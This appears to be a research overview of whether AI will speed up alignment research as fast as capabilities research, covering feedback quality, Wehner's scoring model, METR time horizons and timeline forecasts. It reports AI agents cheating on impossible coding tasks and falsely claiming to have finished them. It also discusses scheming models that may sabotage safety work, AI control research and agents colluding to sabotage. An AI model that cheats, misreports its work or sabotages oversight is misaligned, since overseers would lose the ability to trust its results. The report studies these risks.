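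The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real limit. Capabilities researchers can get around it more easily. If ten papers recommend a new training method, a developer can train a model with it and see whether the model improves, without working out how much the papers' errors overlap.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to catch when AI does the research:

- **Training for approval:** developers train agents partly on human judgements, which rewards research that looks right. The errors that remain will tend to be those that people overlook.
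- **Unfamiliar mistakes:** an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent could give a test away in text that looks harmless to a reviewer.
- **Shared flaws:** copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
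- **Volume:** agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and an assessment that draws on more results has more hidden connections between them.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding:** the alignment of very capable systems may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

Training for approval seems the most convincing of these, because it follows from how developers train models. Unfamiliar mistakes could sometimes be easier to notice, and the file name in the example would be obvious to anyone who looked for such leaks. Agents could also use their speed to repeat one another's experiments. That would catch careless errors, but copies of the same model might misinterpret the result in the same way. Using models from several companies would help to the extent that their training differs.

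The evidence from existing models is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such tasks in 29% of attempts. Both figures date from spring 2026, and newer models have since replaced the two tested. The results show that agents can produce misleading work when a task is too hard. But the testers caught these agents, so the figures don't measure how often reviewers would miss a subtler error in alignment research.

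Bowkis and colleagues use an example from physics to show that iteration usually corrects mistakes. In the 19th century, many physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Iteration corrects mistakes less reliably in fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only through the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

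The most contested part of the argument is how often this would happen. Researchers can correct many mistakes about alignment by watching models that aren't yet dangerous, and Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at evaluating empirical work of this kind. The argument is strongest for errors that appear only when a system is powerful enough to do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to think such errors exist, but they don't estimate how common they are.

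They also doubt that agents will learn to make these judgements from training on easier tasks. Models already write well, but this may not show that skill transfers to fuzzy work, because people can reliably tell good writing from bad and developers can therefore train models on it directly. Developers could instead train agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping they would learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agents will learn to predict a flawed measure. Checking whether they had learned more than that would require someone who can judge the harder task of designing tests.

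Agents could still be writing most alignment papers as soon as they write most of the code for capabilities research. A measure of automation that counted finished tasks would then show safety and capabilities research automated at the same pace. But alignment research that developers have good reason to trust might come later.

### When capabilities become slower to measure

Bowkis and colleagues say that capabilities research, unlike alignment research, has fast feedback and targets that are generally easy to measure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* that this advantage will shrink. Shah is the commenter mentioned earlier who first described the problem as one of task length, then decided it was one of feedback.

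In Shah's view, all capabilities research tries to get more capability for a given cost, so it usually requires measuring capability. Measuring it is quick while models still fail at tasks that take minutes or hours. Once models succeed at nearly all of those tasks, a developer needs longer ones to tell whether a new version is better. The developer must then either speed up these evaluations or find a faster proxy for their results. Shah thinks many areas of alignment research could still make progress with tests that take minutes or hours.

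How long a research team waits for a result depends on how fast the agent works. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in 8 hours, which would hardly delay the team. A task that takes a person a 2,000-hour working year would take the agent 400 hours, or about 17 days, so a team that had to test ten changes one after another would wait more than five months. Running many tasks at the same time would make each result more precise but would not produce it sooner. Shah's argument is therefore much stronger for year-long tasks than for week-long ones.

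Shah makes two exceptions. The first is work on training and inference efficiency, which aims to make a model cheaper to train or run while keeping its capabilities the same, so researchers don't need to measure new ones. This exception may only partly hold, since developers still have to check that the cheaper version is as good, which can be expensive for a full-scale training run.

Pretraining is the other exception, because it already has a good proxy, perplexity, that takes little compute to measure. Perplexity is a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity equals *e* raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so the two measures rank models in the same order. Researchers can calculate it on text the model has not seen, without waiting for the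 model to complete a long task.

In 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare companies' progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), supports using it but objects that it captures only pretraining. OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart. Mowshowitz infers that almost all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and from models that reason before answering. The comparison is imperfect because the models divide text into pieces differently, but it suggests that a large part of capabilities research lies outside Shah's second exception. Pretraining at OpenAI has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the balance may be shifting back toward pretraining.

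Another commenter expected pretraining alone to produce models that could do tasks that take one to three months, but thought that training text would start running out in the early 2030s. Developers would then lose their best general proxy. If so, Shah's problem would become serious later than it first appears, possibly after much of AI research is automated.

Shah thinks short tests are useful in safety research because of the kind of question that safety researchers ask. This is a stronger claim than the one a reader asked about, that the tests are useful only because researchers haven't yet learned the easy lessons from them. Safety researchers want to know whether a system behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it can take over. The natural test would be to let it gain enough power to take over and see what it does, but this would take an extremely long time,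 and researchers could never run it anyway. They have always had to use proxies, many of which are quick to test.

Neither Shah nor Griffin thinks safety researchers can run the test they would most like to run. Griffin sees this as a disadvantage for safety, whereas Shah sees capabilities researchers losing an advantage that safety researchers never had. They disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from proxies.

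Capabilities researchers still have a significant advantage here. If they choose a poor proxy for long tasks, they will find out when the finished model is no better at those tasks, even if this takes months. They can then compare proxies with outcomes and learn which proxies to trust. Safety researchers can make few such comparisons for the failures that matter most. Shah's argument is a good reason to expect capabilities progress to slow down, but a weaker reason to expect short safety tests to be reliable.

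If the problem is waiting for feedback, it is also less of an obstacle to automation. Agents can run evaluations made up of year-long tasks without being good at those tasks, so they could do nearly all of a capabilities team's work and still spend most of their time waiting. Wehner accepted that Shah might know more about task lengths, but still considered feedback quality the main reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first.

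### Cheaper experiments

Safety research has a more straightforward advantage in how much computing power it needs. Carlsmith notes that experiments in empirical alignment research often need much less than capabilities experiments, and Wehner's forecast also favours safety on this factor. When experiments need less computing power, a safety team can run more at once and often get each result sooner. AI also speeds up research more when the experiments are short, as in the research cycle described earlier.

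Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that safety research took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate and says some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing. The figure doesn't show how much computing power safety teams need, because they might use more if they had it.

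Safety research could lose its cost advantage on some questions. Carlsmith points out that if ordinary pretraining produced scheming models, researchers might need to try many different forms of pretraining, which would quickly become expensive. Some safety experiments are also cheap because researchers run them on small or weak models, but the results of those experiments are the hardest to apply to a much more capable system. Capabilities researchers face a similar problem when they test ideas on small models, but they can eventually check the answer with a large training run.

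Some safety work also benefits from large amounts of mediocre output. Ben West, another commenter on Wehner's post, argued that a large collection of mediocre ideas for improving pretraining is probably of little use. But a large collection of examples of an attacker hiding a back door in a program is useful for research on AI control, even if the examples would fool only an amateur. This research develops ways to prevent harm from AI systems that may be misaligned, and AI that can't yet match an expert could therefore speed it up. West made the same point about generating training data, though, so mediocre output also benefits some capabilities research.

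### Differences within safety research

These arguments don't apply equally to every area of safety research. Nobody has measured the areas systematically on all three scales, but their typical tasks suggest rough positions:

| Area | Task length | Feedback delay | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Hours to weeks | Minutes to days | Good for a claim about one mechanism, poor for a claim that nothing dangerous is present |
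| Evaluations | Hours to weeks | Often hours, but growing as models take on longer tasks | Good for the score, poor for what the score implies |
| Scalable oversight | Days to months | Hours with AI judges, days or weeks with human ones | Good where someone knows the answer, poor where nobody does |
| Alignment theory | Weeks to years | Short for a proof, possibly years for a claim about future systems | Good for a proof, poor for whether its assumptions fit real AI |

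Interpretability researchers usually work on existing models, so they don't need to wait for a new one to finish training. If they think part of a model causes it to give a false explanation of its reasoning, they can change that part and see whether the explanation changes. Agents could run and check many such experiments. It is much harder to verify that a model has no harmful goals, because researchers who find none may have looked in the wrong place.

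Evaluations test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. As with automated red teaming, counting a model's failures is easier than judging whether the tests resemble the situations that matter. Shah's argument also applies to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model could carry out a months-long cyberattack may be as slow as testing whether it could complete a months-long engineering project, though tests of a model's honesty in a single conversation can remain short.

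Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to help people judge AI work that they could not judge alone. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Researchers can test this on questions to which they know the answer and the judge does not, then count how often the judge is right. This gives a clear measure of success, and agents could test thousands of variations of the method. It is still unclear whether a method that works on these questions would also work on alignment research that no expert understands.

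Some work in alignment theory is easy to check because it consists of mathematical proofs. An agent might prove that a system with certain properties will never resist correction, and a computer might verify the proof within minutes. Researchers would still have to decide whether companies are likely to build systems with those properties, and whether the proof's definition of "resist correction" matches what the phrase means in practice. AI could greatly speed up the mathematics while the few people able to make those judgements still limited progress on the theory as a whole.

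## Expert judgments and forecasts of the order

Most forecasts of automated AI research give one date for AI R&D as a whole. Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* instead ranks five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research by how soon AI is likely to speed them up tenfold. Wehner expects roughly the same order for any speedup between 2 and 30 times.

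### Wehner's scoring model

Wehner gave each area a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means that AI could speed up the area more easily, so an area with long tasks gets a low score for task length. Each factor has a weight, and an area's total is the weighted average of its scores. For agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, the calculation is

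$$\frac{1.0(7.50)+1.5(7.50)+0.2(5.88)+2.5(7.50)+2.5(6.62)+0.4(9.00)+0.5(8.75)}{8.6} = \frac{63.2}{8.6} \approx 7.35$$

The terms stand for task length, reliance on engineering rather than insight, available training data, feedback quality, freedom from limits on computing power, freedom from sabotage by scheming AI, and companies' incentive to automate the area. The weights add up to 8.6. The same calculation gives this ranking:

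| Area | Purpose | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation and selection | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pretraining algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
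| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Pretraining is the only capabilities area that ranks below some safety areas, because its experiments need so much computing power.

Splitting the gap of 1.24 by factor reveals where it comes from. Each factor contributes the difference between its two averages, times its weight, divided by 8.6:

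| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Freedom from computing limits | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Freedom from sabotage | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
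| Companies' incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |

Task length makes almost no difference to the gap between capabilities and safety research, partly because Wehner gave the two nearly equal scores for it, which Rohin Shah disputed. But even if every capabilities area had the lowest possible score for task length, the gap would only shrink to 0.71. Safety research would come out ahead only if task length also had a weight of more than about 2.3, nearly as much as feedback quality.

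Feedback quality matters far more. If the two kinds of research had equal feedback scores, the gap between them would almost disappear, falling to 0.06. Shah's objection is therefore stronger in its later form, which is about feedback. Shah exempted pretraining and efficiency, which leaves three capabilities areas. Lowering the feedback scores of those three to the safety average would halve the gap, to 0.62.

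Wehner also told Shah that the conclusion did not depend on scheming. The table supports this, since dropping that factor still leaves a gap of 0.94.

A more basic problem with the weighted average is that a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another, even though needing little computing power doesn't help much if AI can't do the work. Alignment theory scores 1.38 for feedback and 1.50 for reliance on engineering, but 10 out of 10 for needing little computing power, which accounts for nearly three quarters of its total.

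An alternative method judges each area only by the lower of its scores on the two most heavily weighted factors, feedback and computing power. Capabilities research still scores higher, at 4.45 to 3.43, but pretraining drops to second from last. The lower score is feedback in all five safety areas and computing power in all five capabilities areas. If Wehner's scores are right, better AI researchers would soon leave capabilities teams waiting for computing power and safety teams unsure whether their results were correct.

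The scores are rough. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast, skimming papers and AI-written reports on the daily work in each area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT then rated the areas. Wehner's ratings counted for five eighths of each final score and the models' ratings for three eighths. The AI ratings are a weak check on Wehner's, since the models have probably learned from the same published arguments about feedback that Wehner started from.

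Wehner also left out how easily researchers can work in parallel, where people slow the process, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers would move between areas. The five capabilities areas reflect how companies build language models today, and inventing a replacement for that approach might take much more insight than the scores account for. No one can convert the scores into dates, so the gap between automating agent scaffolding and automating alignment theory could be six months or ten years.

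After a pilot interview with one researcher, Wehner concluded that it is better to ask about tasks in a recent project than to ask for ratings on abstract scales, such as data availability from 1 to 10. This weakens the case for the scoring model, which consists of such ratings. Wehner now thinks the right approach is to study specific tasks.

### Implementation before hypotheses

Researchers at Epoch AI have taken this approach twice. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities to describe their work and predict which parts AI would take over. The interviewees considered forming hypotheses and planning vital but fairly quick. They said writing and debugging code took much longer, even for senior researchers.

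All eight interviewees expected engineering to drive automation over the next five years, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two predicted that agents would turn a researcher's description into working code and a finished experiment, which might automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four fell in between.

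The researchers also disagreed about how much time a given ability would save. Owen described a task in which an agent replaces one component of a language model, then retrains and tests the model. One researcher thought an AI that could do this would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months.

The interviewees listed reliability, open-ended planning and novelty among the obstacles. One gave an example of why reliability matters so much in research. If an agent tests a new model design and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake, and may have to repeat the work to find out.

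The two optimists' five-year forecast for engineering came true early. By March 2026, less than two years in, METR's Thomas Kwa was already doing much of his work by writing design documents for agents to implement. The interviewees also agreed that implementation would be automated before hypothesis generation, and so far they have been right. But they based this mostly on where researchers spend their time, and a task can take up a lot of time without being easy to automate.

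Epoch AI tried to measure automation task by task in June 2026. Its staff rated each of the more than sixty tasks on its list from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it:

- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up.
- **2:** AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly directs it and reviews everything.
- **3:** AI does large parts of the task, while a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.
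- **4:** AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result.
- **5:** AI completes the task with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI says the ratings are subjective, but the scale makes predictions about the order more precise, because a forecaster can predict which tasks will reach a rating of 4 first and others can check the prediction later. Epoch AI made the list especially detailed for tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new post-training method, because people disagree most about those tasks.

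Epoch AI doesn't know which tasks AI would have to automate to set off a rapid acceleration, so an average over the whole list would be hard to interpret. The list is organized by phase of research rather than by purpose, so it has no separate ratings for safety and capabilities research.

### Two simulated days with stronger AI

METR tried to find out what would hold its researchers back if AI could do most of their implementation. Kwa (2026) ran a two-hour game in which a manager and two researchers played themselves, working on their real projects, and pretended to have AI with a 50% time horizon of 200 hours. In the game, the rest of the world still had the AI of February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR expected AI with a 200-hour horizon in 12 to 18 months.

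The players simulated two days in half-day turns, writing down what they and their agents did each hour. Kwa decided how well the agents did on tasks that were hard to verify. On ordinary software tasks, the imagined AI had an 80% horizon of 40 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The same ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was about a tenth, so the imagined AI was more reliable than today's trend would suggest.

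Most players thought they had worked three to five times as fast as they could with the AI of February 2026. Kwa points out that a threefold gain from a 17-fold longer horizon would mean that speed grows with the horizon to the power of 0.39:

$$17^{0.39} \approx 3$$

At that rate, doubling the horizon makes researchers about 31% faster. A tenfold gain over the AI of February 2026 would take a horizon of roughly 4,400 hours, or more than two working years. If the true gain was fivefold, about 700 hours would be enough. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the estimate because the players may have overestimated how much they would finish.

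Understanding the agents' results slowed the players down, as did checking them when a task was near the limit of what the agents could do. This took most of the players' time, because agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the players had them. One researcher was fully occupied on the second day with working out what his colleagues' agents had built. Players also struggled to keep track of their ideas when they tried several at once. Agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined metric, so players had to arrange their projects to have such a task ready each evening.

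Kwa then sketched a future METR project to test whether several AI agents could work together to sabotage research. An agent builds the whole test in three hours, a job that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. The project still takes about 42 days. Testing public models takes 5 days, human contractors spend 6 days on checks, and fine-tuning some models takes 10. METR also waits 10 days for access to an unreleased model. Some of these steps overlap. Near the end, the company that made the model spends 14 days reviewing the findings, a third of the total.

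The agent works for only about 8 of the project's roughly 1,000 hours, not counting the time to run the tests. Making the agent infinitely fast would shorten the project by less than 1%. Although this is safety research, a lack of new concepts does not hold it back, and most of the delays have little to do with how long any task would take a person.

Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested that agents could loosen these limits by predicting what the slow steps would produce. Each draft might come with an agent's best guess at the reviewers' comments, the survey results and the benchmark scores. Researchers could use these guesses to improve the draft and ask for real feedback only when they expected to learn a lot from it. They could also start long experiments before they knew whether they would need them.

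This would help most where agents predict well. An agent might quickly learn a manager's usual objections, but its guess about whether an experiment provides any evidence about a more capable AI would be hard to check. Cunningham compared the players to heads of research laboratories, who often lack the time to follow detailed arguments and may publish superficial papers as a result. Cunningham worried less about this with agents, because agents make verification easy. This is true for code and calculations, but much less so for the fuzzy judgements in safety research.

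The game involved three people from one organization, and they were guessing. It also assumed that the rest of the world stayed the same, so the companies reviewing METR's findings had no better AI than before. Kwa proposed a version about AI R&D itself, which would better test how capabilities researchers would fare.

### Forecasts of automated coders and researchers

In the milestones set out by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, coding is automated first, then the rest of AI research, then all other intellectual work. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The last milestone before superintelligence is AI that beats top experts at virtually everything.

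In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used a simple calculation to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. They assumed that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. If *u₀* is the current uplift, *u* the uplift an automated coder would provide and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

$$T = d \log_2\left(\frac{u - 1}{u_0 - 1}\right)$$

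Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain in speed doubled every five months and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the automated coder would arrive in 21 months, in May 2028. The result depends heavily on how much AI speeds up engineers now, which nobody knows well. If AI makes them only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range that METR had measured, the automated coder would arrive almost a year later. METR believed its measurement was too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part.

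After considering other methods too, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for the arrival of the automated coder. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

Three months later, the group changed its mind in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The group took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%.

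All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Lifland and Halstead's new dates for the superhuman researcher are earlier than their August dates for the automated coder. If the November forecast is right, coding and research judgement will be automated so close together that their order will matter little.

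The November forecast draws on several methods. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in their model that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 by extrapolating the recent rate of progress in research taste, staff estimates of their own speedup, or the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence because most of the methods depend on data from a single company.

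*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the group has moved too far. Growth in computing power for experiments may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. In one model, if that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any further help from AI. But a company would have good reason to give more computing power to researchers who were becoming more productive, so the effects of computing power and AI help are hard to separate. Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier, which would be surprising if a lead in automated research decided who was ahead.

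Tadepalli says that METR's findings provide no evidence about the last step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. That step may require data from fields outside AI research, or skill at fuzzy tasks that doesn't come from automating AI research. Someone who already expected that step to take a long time has no reason to change their mind based on these findings.

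In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though, if without a slowdown nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

None of these forecasts gives a separate date for safety research. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they want a pause for that reason. They evidently expect AI to take over capabilities research before safety methods are ready, which agrees with Wehner's ranking. A company could also reach their milestone while people still had to decide whether to trust its safety results, because the milestone is defined by which researchers the company would rather have.

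### What has overtaken the older forecasts

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with AI forecasting experience and ten superforecasters, who had excellent records on other questions, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. This meant two years with as much progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional computing power.

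The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI already outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' rose only slightly, to 20.5%. Many already expected AI to beat people by 2027 at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, so they would have learned little from it.

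METR saw some support in this study for the idea that longer time horizons predict automated research. But the imagined projects were also more open-ended than the benchmark tasks, and one participant gave novelty and open-ended planning as reasons to take them more seriously. The study therefore can't separate the effect of task length from the effect of open-endedness.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is already about twice the historical rate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 3. The outcome forecast in the pilot requires that pace on average over two years, so it may still not happen, but 8% now looks low. The pilot's sample was tiny, and METR warned at the time that participants may have understood the definition differently.

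Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considered it unlikely that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Within months, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a 50% time horizon of a month or more on easily verified software tasks. His estimate doesn't refute the forecast, which concerned a higher success rate, but it shows how much the time horizon depends on the kind of task. A simple model that METR published in February 2026 put 99% automation of AI R&D around 2032, five years after the AI Futures Project's latest date for a superhuman researcher.

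The AI Futures Project's forecasts have shifted by more than a year in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026. The group also compares actual progress with *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. In November, the group judged AI's contribution to progress to be five months ahead of the scenario.

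### How much weight judgments can bear

Predictions of the order have so far been more accurate than predictions of the pace. Owen's eight interviewees correctly agreed that engineering would be automated first, but most expected this to happen more slowly than it has. This is only mildly encouraging for Wehner's ranking. Wehner drew on those interviews and on Carlsmith's argument about feedback, and a participant in METR's pilot also cited the interviews, so some of the apparent agreement among experts may come from a few shared sources.

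Researchers are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. Wehner notes that a METR study found such estimates can be very wrong, and answers can vary greatly with how the question is asked. Estimates in informal polls at Anthropic reached 12-fold, whereas Tadepalli calculates a speedup of about 1.3-fold from what OpenAI researchers would give up to keep their best models. Tadepalli once used AI to finish a review in eight hours instead of a working week, and could easily have reported a fivefold speedup, but considered that burst of work unusual.

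If researchers in every area overestimated their speedup by the same factor, the order would not change. But the error is probably larger where results are hard to check, because a researcher who receives a plausible but mistaken analysis will count it as time saved. Safety researchers might then report speedups as large as those of capabilities researchers while making much less progress. Wehner proposes repeated experiments that measure how much AI speeds up researchers in different areas. For safety research, the experiments would also have to test whether the results were right.

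## What benchmarks show about longer tasks

Benchmarks measure what AI can do without relying on researchers' own estimates of how much faster it makes them. The best known is METR's time horizon, which has grown from seconds to about a working week since 2020. Nearly all of that growth comes from tasks that a program can score. Models do much worse on newer tests that people have to judge, and their results on small pieces of capabilities research are mixed.

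### The growth of time horizons

Kwa and colleagues measured the first horizons on 170 tasks, from software jobs that take seconds to the day-long research problems in RE-Bench. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. The people timed to set the task lengths have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.

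Each agent attempts every task six times. The runs should take about a day, but a measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, because METR often has to restart runs when tasks or software break, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Rohin Shah expected measuring capability to become slow once models could do very long tasks, but careful measurement is already slow with tasks that mostly take a person less than a day.

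Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. It then doubled about every four months, or grew eightfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, after METR's November 2026 update.

| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
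| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, later corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure fits the faster trend. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months gives 46 hours by September, around when GPT-6 Astra was released. A doubling every seven months would give only 24 hours.

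Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. This would have made horizons rise quickly while models were passing through that range, but it can't explain why horizons have grown so fast recently, because GPT-5 was already well beyond it. Above 30 minutes, they found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so recent doublings should be about equally hard to achieve. However, this relationship may change again as benchmarks add longer tasks, so they advise reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots.

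### Too few long tasks

METR warns that its original suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both intervals include 40 hours. If horizons double every four months, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers 15 months of progress.

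The intervals overstate the uncertainty about which of two models is better, because both attempt the same tasks and the stronger one usually solves more of them. But the number of hours is still uncertain, and forecasts depend on it.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more. Suppose a model passes half of 31 tasks that each take 12 hours. With so few tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. If the rate is 68% and the slope *β* is 0.6, as for Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio of the horizon *h* to the task length *t* is

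$$\frac{h}{t} = \left(\frac{0.68}{0.32}\right)^{1/0.6} \approx 3.5$$

The horizon could then be as long as 42 hours. By the same calculation at 32%, it could be as short as 3.4 hours. This twelvefold range is close to the thirteenfold range for Opus 4.6. Halving the uncertainty in the success rate would take four times as many long tasks.

Long tasks are expensive to prepare. If skilled people cost $150 an hour, having three of them complete one 40-hour task costs $18,000, and a hundred such tasks cost $1.8 million, not counting failed attempts. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

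The 80% horizon is easier to measure than the 50% horizon because the suite has more tasks of about that length. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, more than three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. That increase is a clearer sign of progress than the change in the 50% horizon from 12 hours to "at least 16".

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so the suite can measure longer horizons than before. But the lengths of the new tasks are also estimates, so the newest horizons depend more than the early ones did on METR's judgement of how long the work would take.

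### Errors in the human times

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. One of his main objections is that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how sensitive the horizons are to errors in the human times. METR treats the average time of the successful attempts as the exact length of a task, even if only a few people tried it. Allowing for uncertainty in those averages widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because successful attempts alone underestimate the length of tasks that some people fail. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical by as much as individuals differ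 from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, even if METR had thousands of tasks.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. Witkin's objection to the sample therefore gives good reason to doubt the horizon lengths in hours, but little reason to doubt the trend.

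The trend could still be biased if METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people. If typical people would need twice as long on those tasks, a rise that METR measured as 1 to 16 hours over 16 months would really be 1 to 32 hours. That is five doublings instead of four, so the doubling time would be 3.2 months instead of 4. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

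*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range of the leading models' horizons in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The post also suggests that the horizon adds little to a plain count of tasks solved. This is largely true when comparing models on one suite, since a model that solves more tasks nearly always gets a longer horizon. The hours matter when people use them to predict what AI will do outside the suite, and the choice of tasks causes the most problems for those predictions.

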